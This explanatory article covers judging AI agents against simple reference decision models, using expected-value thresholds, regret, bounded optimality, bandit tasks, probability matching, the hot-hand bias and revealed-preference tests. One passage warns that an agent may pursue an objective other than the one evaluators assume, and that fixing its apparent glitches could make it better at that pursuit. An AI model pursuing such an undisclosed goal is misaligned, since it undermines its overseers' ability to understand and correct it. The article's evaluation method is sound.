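# Judging AI agents against simple reference models when their objectives are unknown

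## What it means to judge an agent against a reference model

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions on its own in pursuit of some objective. It might write and run code, buy and sell, or answer a question or decline to. Its makers usually cannot observe that objective directly, so evaluators often compare what the agent did with what a simple, fully specified decision-maker, called the reference model, would have done in its place. The method is older than AI. Economists compare shoppers with an ideal consumer, and biologists compare foraging animals with an ideal forager. In each field, when the agent's behavior differs from the reference model's, the agent may have made a mistake or the reference model may be wrong.

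Suppose an evaluator offers an agent a programming job that pays $1 if the code passes its tests and costs the agent $1 if the code fails. From the agent's record on similar jobs, the evaluator puts its chance of success at 60%. Accepting is then worth 0.60 × $1 − 0.40 × $1 = $0.20 on average, and declining is worth nothing. The agent declines. (The example is hardly far-fetched: Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, put contracts on these terms to language models, the text-generating systems behind most current agents.)

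That one line of arithmetic contains a complete reference model. Its objective (the function that scores outcomes, also called a reward or utility function) is dollars gained. Its belief is the 60%, and its options are to accept or decline. Its decision rule, the procedure that turns an objective and beliefs into a choice, is to take whichever option pays more on average. Implicitly, the model also has no limit on computation and uses no time or resources to reach its answer.

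The same rule also works as a threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general form for any choice between acting and holding back. Act when the probability that acting is right reaches

threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly).

A failed job costs $1 and a missed success forgoes $1, so the threshold is 50%, and 60% clears it.

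### Readings of one refusal

Each explanation of the refusal amounts to changing some part of the reference model until declining comes out as its choice.

| Reading | Part it changes | What accepting is worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It miscalculated | Decision rule | $0.20, which it failed to act on |
| It puts its chance at 45% | Beliefs | 0.45 − 0.55 = −$0.10 |
| It counts a lost dollar double | Objective | 0.60 − 0.80 = −$0.20 |
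| It pursues something other than money | Objective | Whatever that objective makes of the job |
| It is holding out for a better job | Options | $0.20, less the better job it would miss |
| Thinking the offer through costs too much | Limits on computation | Less than the cost of finding out |

Of these, miscalculation is the plain case of error, in which the agent makes a choice that is worse than an available one by its own objective and the information it has. It is also quite a likely explanation, at least for small models. Yamin and colleagues gave six of them short written cases, such as whether a student will drop out, and had each model report a probability and pick an action in the same response. When the models answered without working through their reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Written-out reasoning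 cut that to 5–8% in three of the six, so the failure is far from universal. The mistake also may not be in the arithmetic. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistaken goals, plans and actions, and an agent that calculated correctly but then output the wrong word would have made a mistaken action.

By contrast, an agent that puts the chance of success at 45% and declines has chosen well given its belief. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method based on the possibility that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the method inferred how they expected the craft to respond. Those inferred expectations explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. In simulation, a standard technique for inferring objectives from behaviour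 got the objective wrong when it assumed that users knew the true rules, but could learn it accurately when it used the rules users believed in. An evaluator who insists on the 60% could likewise mistake a low estimate for a strange objective. The 45% may even be the better estimate, since the evaluator has only a record on similar jobs to go by.

An agent's beliefs can also shift when money is at stake. Yamin and colleagues asked for a probability before mentioning any payoffs, then asked again with the payoffs stated and the evidence unchanged. Without written-out reasoning, the answers moved by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, beyond random variation. An agent could therefore report 60% when nothing is at stake and 45% when a dollar is, a shift of only 0.15. It would then be unclear whether the refusal reflects a belief or a fault in how the agent handles beliefs.

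Caution means giving up some average payoff to avoid a loss, wait for information or keep options open. An evaluator can model it in the objective or in the decision rule. One way to put it in the objective is to give losses extra weight. If the agent counts each lost dollar as λ dollars, accepting is worth 0.60 − 0.40λ, so declining is better once λ exceeds 1.5. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the objective in plain dollars and use the maximin rule, under which an agent takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −$1 for accepting and $0 for declining, so a maximin agent declines unless winning is certain. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, list this rule among behaviours that look irrational but can still be the best available, for instance against an adversary.

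Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that much of language models' apparent irrationality is a mismatch of objectives and not a failure of reasoning, because the models first learn to predict the next word but evaluators score them on truth and coherence. This seems a fair warning but too simple an explanation, since developers then train the models towards other goals, and, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note, this later training often conflicts with the first. An agent whose training penalised failed submissions more than it rewarded earnings might turn down the job for that reason alone.

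The reference model's list of options may also be wrong. If accepting would keep the agent from taking other work, and a job with a 75% chance is likely to come along next, waiting may be worth more than the $0.20. If the offer leaves out the penalty, no threshold exists, and the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing figure and make no choice, a third option that the reference model doesn't include. Yamin and colleagues also built such cases, and without training or written-out reasoning, their models correctly identified what was missing, if anything was, on only 11–43% of items.

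### Shortfall and error

The usual measure of the gap between agent and reference model is the shortfall, which the technical literature calls regret:

shortfall = V(reference model's choice) − V(agent's choice)

V is the average score of a choice under the reference model's objective and beliefs. For the declined job, the difference in V is $0.20 − $0 = $0.20, and for a run of jobs the evaluator adds up or averages the differences. The figure is $0.20 in every row of the table above because the formula does not include the agent's own objective.

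This is a sensible way to build the measure. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) treat the utility function as "external to the agent". It defines the problem the designer wants solved, and an agent may do well by it without representing it. An employer who wants dollars loses 20 cents on average from the refusal, whatever caused it. That may be all the employer needs to know to decide whether to keep using the agent.

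Shortfall is unreliable evidence of error, though, because a cautious agent can have a large shortfall without making an error, and an agent can err without having any shortfall. Suppose an agent believes its chance is 45%, miscalculates, and accepts. By its own estimate, accepting loses 10 cents on average, yet the evaluator measures no shortfall. Single outcomes are even weaker evidence, since refusing saves the agent a dollar four times in ten.

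### How much thinking the standard allows

Thinking takes time and electricity, and an agent judged against a reference model that ignores this can be faulted for failing to do the impossible. Russell and Subramanian sort the possible standards by how they treat this problem. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. It doesn't need to be omniscient, because the expectation is over its own beliefs, but it would have to compute instantly, so no such agent exists outside trivial settings.

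Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If the job offer lapses after a minute, a calculatively rational agent may decide to accept it an hour later. An observer who sees only that the agent took no job can't tell whether the agent refused the offer or let it lapse.

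One repair is to have the agent choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality. But choosing what to think about also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem. They propose bounded optimality instead, which compares whole programs:

best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

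E is the range of situations the agent will face, weighted by probability, and V is the average score across them, including the effects of delays. Perfect rationality means maximising V over every conceivable mapping from observations to actions, even those that no program on the machine could deliver in time, whereas bounded optimality considers only what the machine can do. The best program under bounded optimality may still choose badly on a given occasion.

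Russell and Subramanian prove that when each unit of time costs a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time cost. In the job offer example, suppose half of all offers have a 60% chance of success and are worth $0.20, while the other half have a 30% chance and are worth −$0.40. The agent can tell them apart only by studying the task, which costs $0.15 in computation. Accepting every offer without studying it loses $0.10 on average. Studying each offer and accepting only the good ones earns $0.10 on average before the cost of computation and loses $0.05 after it. Declining every offer without studying it earns zero, so it is the best of the three programs, even though it forgoes $0.20 by the standard of perfect rationality on the offer the evaluator looked at.

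The relevant quantity is the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies the idea to current agents, arguing that the quality of a decision may need to be judged relative to the information, time and resources the agent had when it made the decision. By this standard, an agent can also be too careful. Checking for everything that could go wrong in a trivial job wastes more effort than it saves, and *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) classes such behaviour as irrational, though a casual observer might call it cautious.

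It is doubtful that real models economise in this way. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with models that write out their reasoning before answering, using the same visual puzzle. People spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, and some failed attempts involved very few moves, which is consistent with people giving up when further work looked unpromising. The models, however, reasoned for longer on the attempts that failed. This makes it a little harder to explain a quick refusal from such a model as an attempt to save effort. The evidence is indirect, though, because the task was to solve puzzles, not to decide whether to accept a paid offer.

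The bounded standard is also hard to apply, because the best program is usually unknown. Russell and Subramanian could be sure that a best chess program existed for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, but they could not say what it was. An evaluator also cannot assume that some optimising process has already found the best program. Several accounts hold that the mind is well adapted to its limits. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve under these accounts is itself intractable. The proof concerns evolution, but it gives no reason to expect training to do better.

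The standard can also be too lenient. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as including the cost of thinking in the agent's utility function, which accounts for behaviour that at first appears suboptimal. Refusing an offer unread is right if studying it costs $0.15 but wrong if studying it costs $0.05. An evaluator who sets that cost after seeing the refusal can justify nearly any behaviour, so the figure has to come from independent evidence, such as the agent's actual computing bill. This problem is general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that several interpretations of an agent's behaviour can fit all the data.

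### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose the evaluator treats the agent's caution as an error and retrains it to accept offers it would have declined. If the agent was right about its chances, or if losing a dollar hurts its owner more than gaining one helps, the retraining has removed useful caution. The loss can be substantial, since in the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, one model's profits rose as it learned to decline more of them.

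The opposite mistake is to dismiss a different objective as a glitch. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) offers a test for irrationality when the observer doesn't know the goal. Under this test, one course of action is strictly less rational than another if it is less efficient for every candidate goal. In the paper's example, a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes doesn't help with fried eggs, but it isn't proof of irrationality because the cook might be making boiled potatoes. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, so the observer can call it irrational. But that judgment depends on the list of candidate goals. If the list also included roast chicken, heating the oven would make sense. Similarly, an evaluator who considers only money and leisure as candidate objectives will treat the pursuit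 of anything else as noise, and the agent will go on pursuing it. Worse, trying to fix the supposed glitch, for example by improving the agent's arithmetic or giving it more time to think, may make the agent more effective at that pursuit.

The evaluator faces the same kind of choice as the agent did, so the same formula applies. If retraining a harmless agent does one unit of harm and overlooking a different objective does nine, retraining is justified when the probability of a different objective exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A milder first step, such as repeating the offer with a smaller penalty, does less harm if the agent is harmless, so it is justified at a lower probability.

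## Choosing the reference model and checking it before the agent

A shortfall shows only that the agent and the reference model chose differently, and the reference model usually takes less work to inspect. The evaluator first lists every assumption made in building it. For the programming job that the agent declined, the list looks like this.

| Part | The evaluator's assumption | What to find out |
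|---|---|---|
| Objective | Dollars gained | Did the instructions mention money, or anything else that counts? |
| Beliefs | A 60% chance of success | Did the agent see the record behind the 60%? |
| Options | Accept or decline | Could it also ask a question, or wait? |
| Horizon | This offer only | Did anyone tell it how many offers would follow? |
| Decision rule | Highest average payoff | Did anyone ask for the best average, or for safety? |

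The horizon is how far ahead the reference model counts payoffs, here a single offer. For each row, the evaluator checks whether the agent was told the fact or could have worked it out. If neither is true, the evaluator can tell the agent and repeat the offer, or rebuild the reference model without that fact. The evaluator can still use a better-informed reference model to measure how much payoff the agent loses by not knowing the fact, but not to show that the agent made an error.

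A reference model can have the wrong horizon, wrong assumptions about the world or arithmetic errors. The last two mistakes have led researchers to call people and animals irrational too quickly.

### How many choices are left

Suppose an agent can use a familiar tool that works 55% of the time, or a new one. The new tool works either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. Each success earns a point. With one try left, the new tool earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 points on average, so the familiar tool is better.

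With ten tries left, the agent can test the new tool once and then decide:

- The test itself is worth 0.50.
- If the new tool works, which has a probability of 0.5, the chance that it is the good kind rises to 90%. Each later try is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and nine of them are worth 7.38.
- If it fails, the agent goes back to the familiar tool, and nine tries are worth 9 × 0.55 = 4.95.

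The total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 7.38 + 0.5 × 4.95, or about 6.67, compared with 5.5 for always using the familiar tool. An agent that keeps updating its estimate after later failures does slightly better. Testing is worthwhile even with only two tries left, earning 1.185 points compared with 1.10.

A reference model with a horizon of one try records a shortfall of 0.05 on the first choice. Half the time, the test also fails and the agent goes back to the familiar tool. The evaluator then sees what looks like a poor choice, followed by a bad result and a change of mind, though all three are part of the better plan. The reverse can also happen. An agent that knows it has one try left and still picks the new tool has made an error if it wants only points.

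Researchers study this trade-off with bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave two such tasks to language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and compared them with three standard algorithms and with existing data from people who had played the same games. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. Of the algorithms, upper confidence bound adds a bonus to the estimated payoffs of options that have been tried little. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. ε-greedy usually picks the option that has done best so far, but occasionally picks at random.

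The easier task had two options whose average payoffs stayed fixed for ten rounds. The 45 people chose the option that looked best so far in 89% of rounds, the language models in 84–96% and the algorithms in 88–91%. Their total shortfalls differed by about the amount lost through one poor choice.

The other task ran for 300 rounds, with four options whose payoffs drifted. The 31 people had a much lower shortfall than either the language models or the algorithms. Written-out reasoning brought the models closer to the people, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, did better than the algorithms. But even the reasoning models did almost no directed exploration, which means deliberately trying the options they had the least information about. The models tended to settle on one option by about round 50, as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm did. Zhang and colleagues interpret this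 as over-commitment by players that treated the payoffs as fixed.

An evaluator who used that algorithm as the reference model would have given people lower scores for departing from it, even though they earned more. The algorithm is a reasonable choice in theory, but its guarantees assume fixed payoffs and a horizon that grows long, and neither task met both conditions.

This study's measure of shortfall can rank players against each other, but it can't show how much of anyone's shortfall was avoidable. In the two-option task, the reference in every round was the option with the higher true average, which no player could have known at the start. In the four-option task, it was whichever option happened to pay most in that round, so even a player who knew every average would have fallen short.

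Zhang and colleagues also tried a theoretical standard for how fast exploration should decrease. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly reduced their exploration, while o3-mini settled too early by this standard. But the standard concerns how losses grow over a very long run, so it wouldn't show that an agent settled too early in a ten-round game.

A fairer reference player appears in the work of Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their game has four buttons. One of them shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, and then names the one that favours red. Presses earn nothing in themselves, so there is no conflict between learning and earning. Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy exactly,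 and it wins 67.8% of games, because the evidence is sometimes misleading or too thin. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%. They lost 39% of their games, then, but only about 7 points of that came from their own choices. (The comparison is fair to the extent that players know the 90% and 50% rates, on which the best strategy relies.)

An exact reference player also lets evaluators divide a player's shortfall into two losses. Guiomar and colleagues took the evidence that each player had gathered and calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with it. The gap between this figure and 67.8% is the loss from gathering evidence badly, and the gap between this figure and the player's actual score is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight language models, extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points,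 but the loss from bad evidence gathering by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but all of them gathered evidence less well. A low score for such a model may therefore be a poor measure of how well it weighs the evidence it has found.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, removed the question of horizon differently, by giving language models a finished record of payoffs and asking only for the best next choice. This left no reason to explore. In the simplest version, the right answer was the option with the highest average payoff, which any agent could compute from the record. GPT-5-mini chose it every time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often did not.

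In a harder version, the best option depended on the situation, which the prompt described in numbers or words. Harris and Slivkins counted an answer as correct if it had the highest true average payoff. A noisy record may not reveal which option that is, so a model's score is hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, they ran a linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, on the same kind of record. On a text-based task where the true relationship wasn't a straight line, the regression was right only 70% of the time, and every language model they tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse. So the record held more information than the models used. The models were more useful for exploring, where they could suggest promising candidates when there were too many options to try one by one, such as possible titles for a research paper.

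### What kind of world the agent expects

In one of psychology's oldest choice experiments, a player repeatedly guesses whether a ball will appear on the left or the right. Each round is independent, and the ball appears on the left 70% of the time, so a player who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time. Many people guess left on about 70% of rounds and right on about 30%, a habit called probability matching. They are correct only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

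The reference model used to fault these players assumes that the rounds are independent and the chances never change. The experimenter knows this, but the players usually have to find it out. In the 70/30 game, a player who guesses whichever side the ball appeared on last matches the split exactly, because the guesses copy the outcomes one round late. But if the ball stayed on the same side four times in five, and favoured neither side overall, copying would be right 80% of the time and always guessing left only half the time. Relying on a short memory can be defended in a similar way. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) points out that a player who follows the majority of the last three outcomes guesses left 78.4% of the time. This player is right on about 61% of rounds, which is 9 points worse than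 always guessing left, but that loss might be worth accepting in a world that changes often.

Feher da Silva and colleagues had 84 young adults play the 70/30 game and fitted a learning model to their choices. They estimated that 85% of the players looked for patterns and expected each outcome to depend on the previous one or two. Looking for patterns seems to have hurt performance only a little, by an estimated 6%, compared with 19% for exploring and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes. One might expect all three behaviours from people who are unsure how the outcomes arise, and this is the explanation Feher da Silva and colleagues give. The percentages depend on their learning model, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

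Whether the uncertainty justifies the behaviour is another matter. The player sees where the ball went after every guess, and so learns what the other guess would have earned. Exploring therefore brings no information, however long the horizon. A player can also hunt for patterns while guessing left every time, as the psychologists Koehler and James objected. There is a reason to guess right only once some suspected pattern makes the right side the likelier one for the next round. Expecting a patterned world explains matching better than it excuses it. (Spreading guesses can also serve a population's long-run growth, since a bad round then can't wipe out everyone at once.)

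Matching is not what people or animals do by default, either. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, ran preregistered experiments with people and Guinea baboons. With two shapes to choose from, rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, only 5 of 20 people were choosing the better shape almost every time by the end. With three shapes, rewarded 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, 12 of 20 were. In a version twice as long, 13 of 39 did so with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three. People seem to stop searching for patterns, and therefore stop matching, when a third option makes the search harder. The baboons all settled on the better shape in both versions.

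Saldana and colleagues then changed the rules so that after a wrong choice only the correct shape stayed on the screen, and touching it brought the food. Of 13 baboons, just two still seemed to favour the better shape consistently. Most touched the same spot whatever appeared there, which looks like random choice to an evaluator who counts correct first touches. But every trial now ended in food, and a wrong choice only meant one extra touch, so an evaluator who counted pellets would find no shortfall. People playing under equivalent rules behaved much as before.

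Starlings made choices that look considerably worse in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015). The birds chose between a key that gave food 20% of the time and one that gave it 50% of the time. The first key changed colour at once to show whether food was coming, while the second key's colour revealed nothing. Either way the bird waited ten seconds, and it could do nothing with the information. By the end of training, the six birds chose the informative key 99.9% of the time and so gave up 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it when its chance of food fell to 10%. At 5% their preference became unreliable, and at zero they switched to the other key. Food was a sensible objective to assume because the researchers kept the birds at about 90% of their free-feeding weight, though hunger can itself change what an animal prefers.

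The birds understood the signals, which rules out the simplest kind of false belief. When Vasconcelos and colleagues offered them the colours directly, they chose the one that meant certain food over the uninformative ones in 83–89% of cases, and almost always preferred an uninformative colour to the one that meant no food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that the preference suits the wild, where a predator that sees its prey escape stops chasing. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds. A predator that pursues the informative prey catches one in five and abandons the other four chases immediately, so it spends ten seconds chasing per catch. The uninformative prey takes two full chases per catch, or twenty seconds, so the informative prey yields twice as many catches for the same time spent chasing.

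But the count leaves out the time spent finding prey. If each search took 25 seconds, the gap between trials in the laboratory, a catch would take 5 × 25 + 10 = 135 seconds with the informative prey and 2 × 25 + 20 = 70 seconds with the other. The birds' preference would be best only if a search took less than about three seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues address this by assuming that the birds ignore search time when comparing options, and they give reasons from learning theory why animals might. That is a plausible account of how the birds choose, but it doesn't make their choice the best one in nature whenever information is usable.

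The better support for the account comes from a prediction that could have failed. If the preference depends on how long the bird waits for food it knows won't come, then moving the signal to the end of the ten seconds should remove the preference. In a second experiment it did, and birds with the delayed signal almost always took the 50% key. A rival explanation was that the rare good-news colour was especially exciting. But when the researchers removed that colour and kept the bad-news one, the birds preferred the 50% key only at first, and ended up choosing the informative key 97.7% of the time. An AI agent could carry over a habit in the same way. If early warnings of failure let it stop and save effort during training, it might favour tasks with instant feedback even in an evaluation where it can't stop.

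### Whether the arithmetic is right

A reference model can have the right objective, horizon and world, and still give the wrong standard because someone miscalculated what it would do. The best-known case began in 1985, when the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief in the "hot hand", that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. They found no evidence for it and called it a cognitive illusion, and for about thirty years it was a standard example of human irrationality.

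Their reference model was a steady shooter, whose chance of scoring is always the same. They expected such a shooter to do equally well after runs of hits and runs of misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is wrong for the statistic in question. Three flips of a fair coin show why.

| Sequence | Flips right after a head | Share that are heads |
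|---|---|---|
| TTT | None | – |
| TTH | None | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a flip to record. The average of their shares is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Pooling the eight recorded flips gives four heads, or 50%. The bias comes from averaging the sequences' shares, which gives HHH, with two recorded heads, the same weight as HTT, with one recorded tail.

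The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. For the same reason, the expected share of heads after a run of tails is too high, so comparing the two more than doubles the bias. A steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots should appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

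In the 1985 experiment, 26 college players took up to 100 shots each, from distances at which they were expected to make about half. They scored 49% after three hits and 45% after three misses. Compared with zero, the difference looked negligible. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's shooting percentage, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, which was statistically significant. A later replication with 40 shots per player had a larger bias, about 20 points, and correcting for it changed the difference from −2 points to +18.

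They confirmed the result with a method that doesn't depend on the formula. They shuffled the order of a player's hits and misses many times and calculated the same statistic for each shuffled record. The shuffled records show what a steady shooter with that many hits would produce, including the bias, so the real record can be compared with them.

The research blog Data Colada separates the claim that there is no hot hand from the claim that people think it is larger than it is. The correction removes the original evidence for the first claim, and therefore the case that merely believing in the hot hand is irrational. The second claim could still be true, but the evidence on it is mixed. People do seem to detect something, since Miller and Sanjurjo report that in the 1985 betting data, players scored about 7 percentage points more often on shots that bettors had predicted they would make.

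Researchers also dispute how strong the new evidence is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the 1985 data, adjusting for the number of players tested. Only one of the 26 stood out consistently, a shooter who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They conclude that shooting isn't random for every player all of the time, but that the evidence against randomness in this experiment is confined to that one man. They also calculate that four controlled shooting experiments, including this one, were too small to detect streakiness of a realistic size. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the reversal rested largely on one statistic and a data set too small for testing individuals, and they turn to four controlled experiments, including repeated sessions with the same players. It seems that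 the hot hand exists for some players, that its usual size is uncertain, and that nobody has yet shown that believers overrate it.

An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose an agent passes half its programming jobs and becomes a little more confident after three passes in a row. The evaluator takes the records of many runs of 100 jobs, calculates the pass rate after three straight passes in each run, and averages those rates. The average is below 50%, so the agent appears to gain confidence when it should lose it, but an agent with a constant 50% chance of passing each job would produce the same average.

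### Checks to run before scoring an agent

1. Put the reference model through its own test. Simulate it on the task many times and run the results through the same scoring code. If its average score isn't the one the evaluator planned to treat as perfect, the target is wrong. Where simulation is difficult, shuffling the agent's own record may do the same job.

2. Rebuild the reference model from the agent's instructions and observations alone, and report its score beside that of the all-knowing version. In the four-button game, the two figures would be 67.8% and 100%.

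3. Vary the assumptions that nobody stated to the agent. With the new tool above, the best first choice changes when the horizon goes from one try to two. If a change that small reverses the verdict, the evaluator should state the horizon and run the test again.

4. Plant a known fault. Simulate agents with a fault just large enough to matter, and count how often the test catches them. If it catches one in five, a clean result for the real agent means very little.

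5. Try some simple rivals, such as a regression, a fixed rule or a few people. A rival that scores higher on the same information shows that the reference model isn't a good standard for this task.

6. Fix the reference model before looking at the agent's choices. If the choices later suggest a different one, use it to predict the result of a new experiment, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they delayed the signal, before using it to excuse or blame the agent.

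## Testing whether any single objective fits the choices

A reference model can have the right horizon, beliefs and arithmetic but the wrong objective. A consistency test avoids this problem by asking only whether the agent's choices could all serve one fixed objective, whatever it is. Economists developed such tests under the name of revealed preference, which means inferring what buyers prefer from what they chose and what else they could have afforded. According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), revealed preference gives the economic assumption of rationality its empirical meaning.

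### From purchases to preferences

Suppose a programming agent has $10 a day to spend on computing hours and test runs, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of an hour | Price of a test run | What the agent bought | What it paid | What the other day's bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 hours, 4 runs | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 hours, 2 runs | $10 | $8 |

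On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle for $8 and spent the other $2 on something extra. It bought 2 hours and 4 runs instead, so it must prefer that bundle to 4 hours and 2 runs. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase shows the opposite preference. No fixed objective can rank each bundle above the other. (This assumes that the agent always has some use for a little more. An agent that cares about neither good could buy anything without contradicting itself.)

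With more purchases, a contradiction can involve a chain of choices. For example, the agent buys A when it could have afforded B, buys B when it could have afforded C, and then buys C when A was cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules this out. If such a chain leads from A to C, the agent must never buy C when A costs less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is at least one well-behaved objective that every purchase maximises within the agent's budget. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that once an agent's purchases pass this test, no further test of the same purchases can show that the agent lacked a consistent objective.

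Afriat's theorem also gives a way to search for the objective. The evaluator looks for a score u for each bundle, and a positive number λ for what an extra dollar was worth on each day, such that for every pair of days s and t

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at day t's prices − what the agent paid on day t).

For the two purchases above, this requires u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −2λ(Monday) and u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −2λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ(Monday) − 2λ(Tuesday), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

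A pass-or-fail test treats a one-cent mistake the same as one worth half the budget, so Afriat also proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The evaluator picks a fraction e and counts a bundle as passed over only if it would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, at which the choices don't contradict each other. In the example, the agent passed over an $8 bundle while spending $10, so the choices contradict each other for any e above 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. This means some objective ranks each purchase above everything that would have cost at least 20% less, and no objective does so for a smaller percentage.

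A single contradictory pair can determine the CCEI for fifty purchases. A CCEI of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the purchases satisfy GARP. If the agent had paid $11 on Tuesday for 4 hours and 3 runs, which would have cost exactly $10 on Monday, the two purchases would violate GARP. But any cut to the budget, however small, would remove Monday's comparison, so the CCEI would be 1. Andrews proves that evaluators can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random. Evaluators can instead measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. If the original two days' prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle for $8 on the day the agent passed it over, sell it to the agent for $10 the next day, and repeat this indefinitely.

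### How easily a random chooser passes

In the example, an agent that picks a point on each budget at random contradicts itself only if Monday's bundle has fewer than 3⅓ hours and Tuesday's has fewer than 3⅓ test runs. Each of these has a one-in-three chance, so the agent fails the test one time in nine. Its average CCEI is about 0.98.

The result depends on how far the two budgets overlap. If Tuesday's budget were $19, Tuesday's purchase would almost always be too expensive on Monday, and the random agent would fail less than 2% of the time. If the agent could afford everything on one day that it could afford on the other, and more, it could not fail as long as it spent its whole budget.

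A test's power is the share of faulty agents it catches. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars suggested measuring it with simulated random choosers, which is a version of planting a known fault. Using more budgets increases power a great deal. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets with random prices, and 99.9% of its simulated random choosers failed. But random choice is an easy fault to catch, and the same test might miss an agent that makes only occasional mistakes.

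Using more goods lets the test catch another kind of inconsistency, but it can also make a random chooser more likely to pass. A set of purchases can contain a contradictory chain without a contradictory pair only when there are at least three goods. However, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of budgets and under certain conditions on prices, a random chooser's probability of failing shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. This happens because the cost of a random basket at another day's prices averages over many price changes, so it hardly varies from basket to basket. Every possible cycle then contains at least one basket that was almost certainly too expensive on the day in question, which makes a contradiction very unlikely.

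CCEI scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare. The people in Chen and colleagues' experiment averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. This lower average doesn't show that the second group was less rational, because they had twice as many chances to choose inconsistently.

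### What language models do

Chen and colleagues ran the first such test on a language model, GPT-3.5, which is now mainly of historical interest. Each run had 25 tasks, and in each task the model divided 100 points between two goods. The four versions of the test used different pairs: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times. The model's average CCEI was at least 0.997 in every version, higher than people's, and between 81 and 95 of each hundred runs had no violations.

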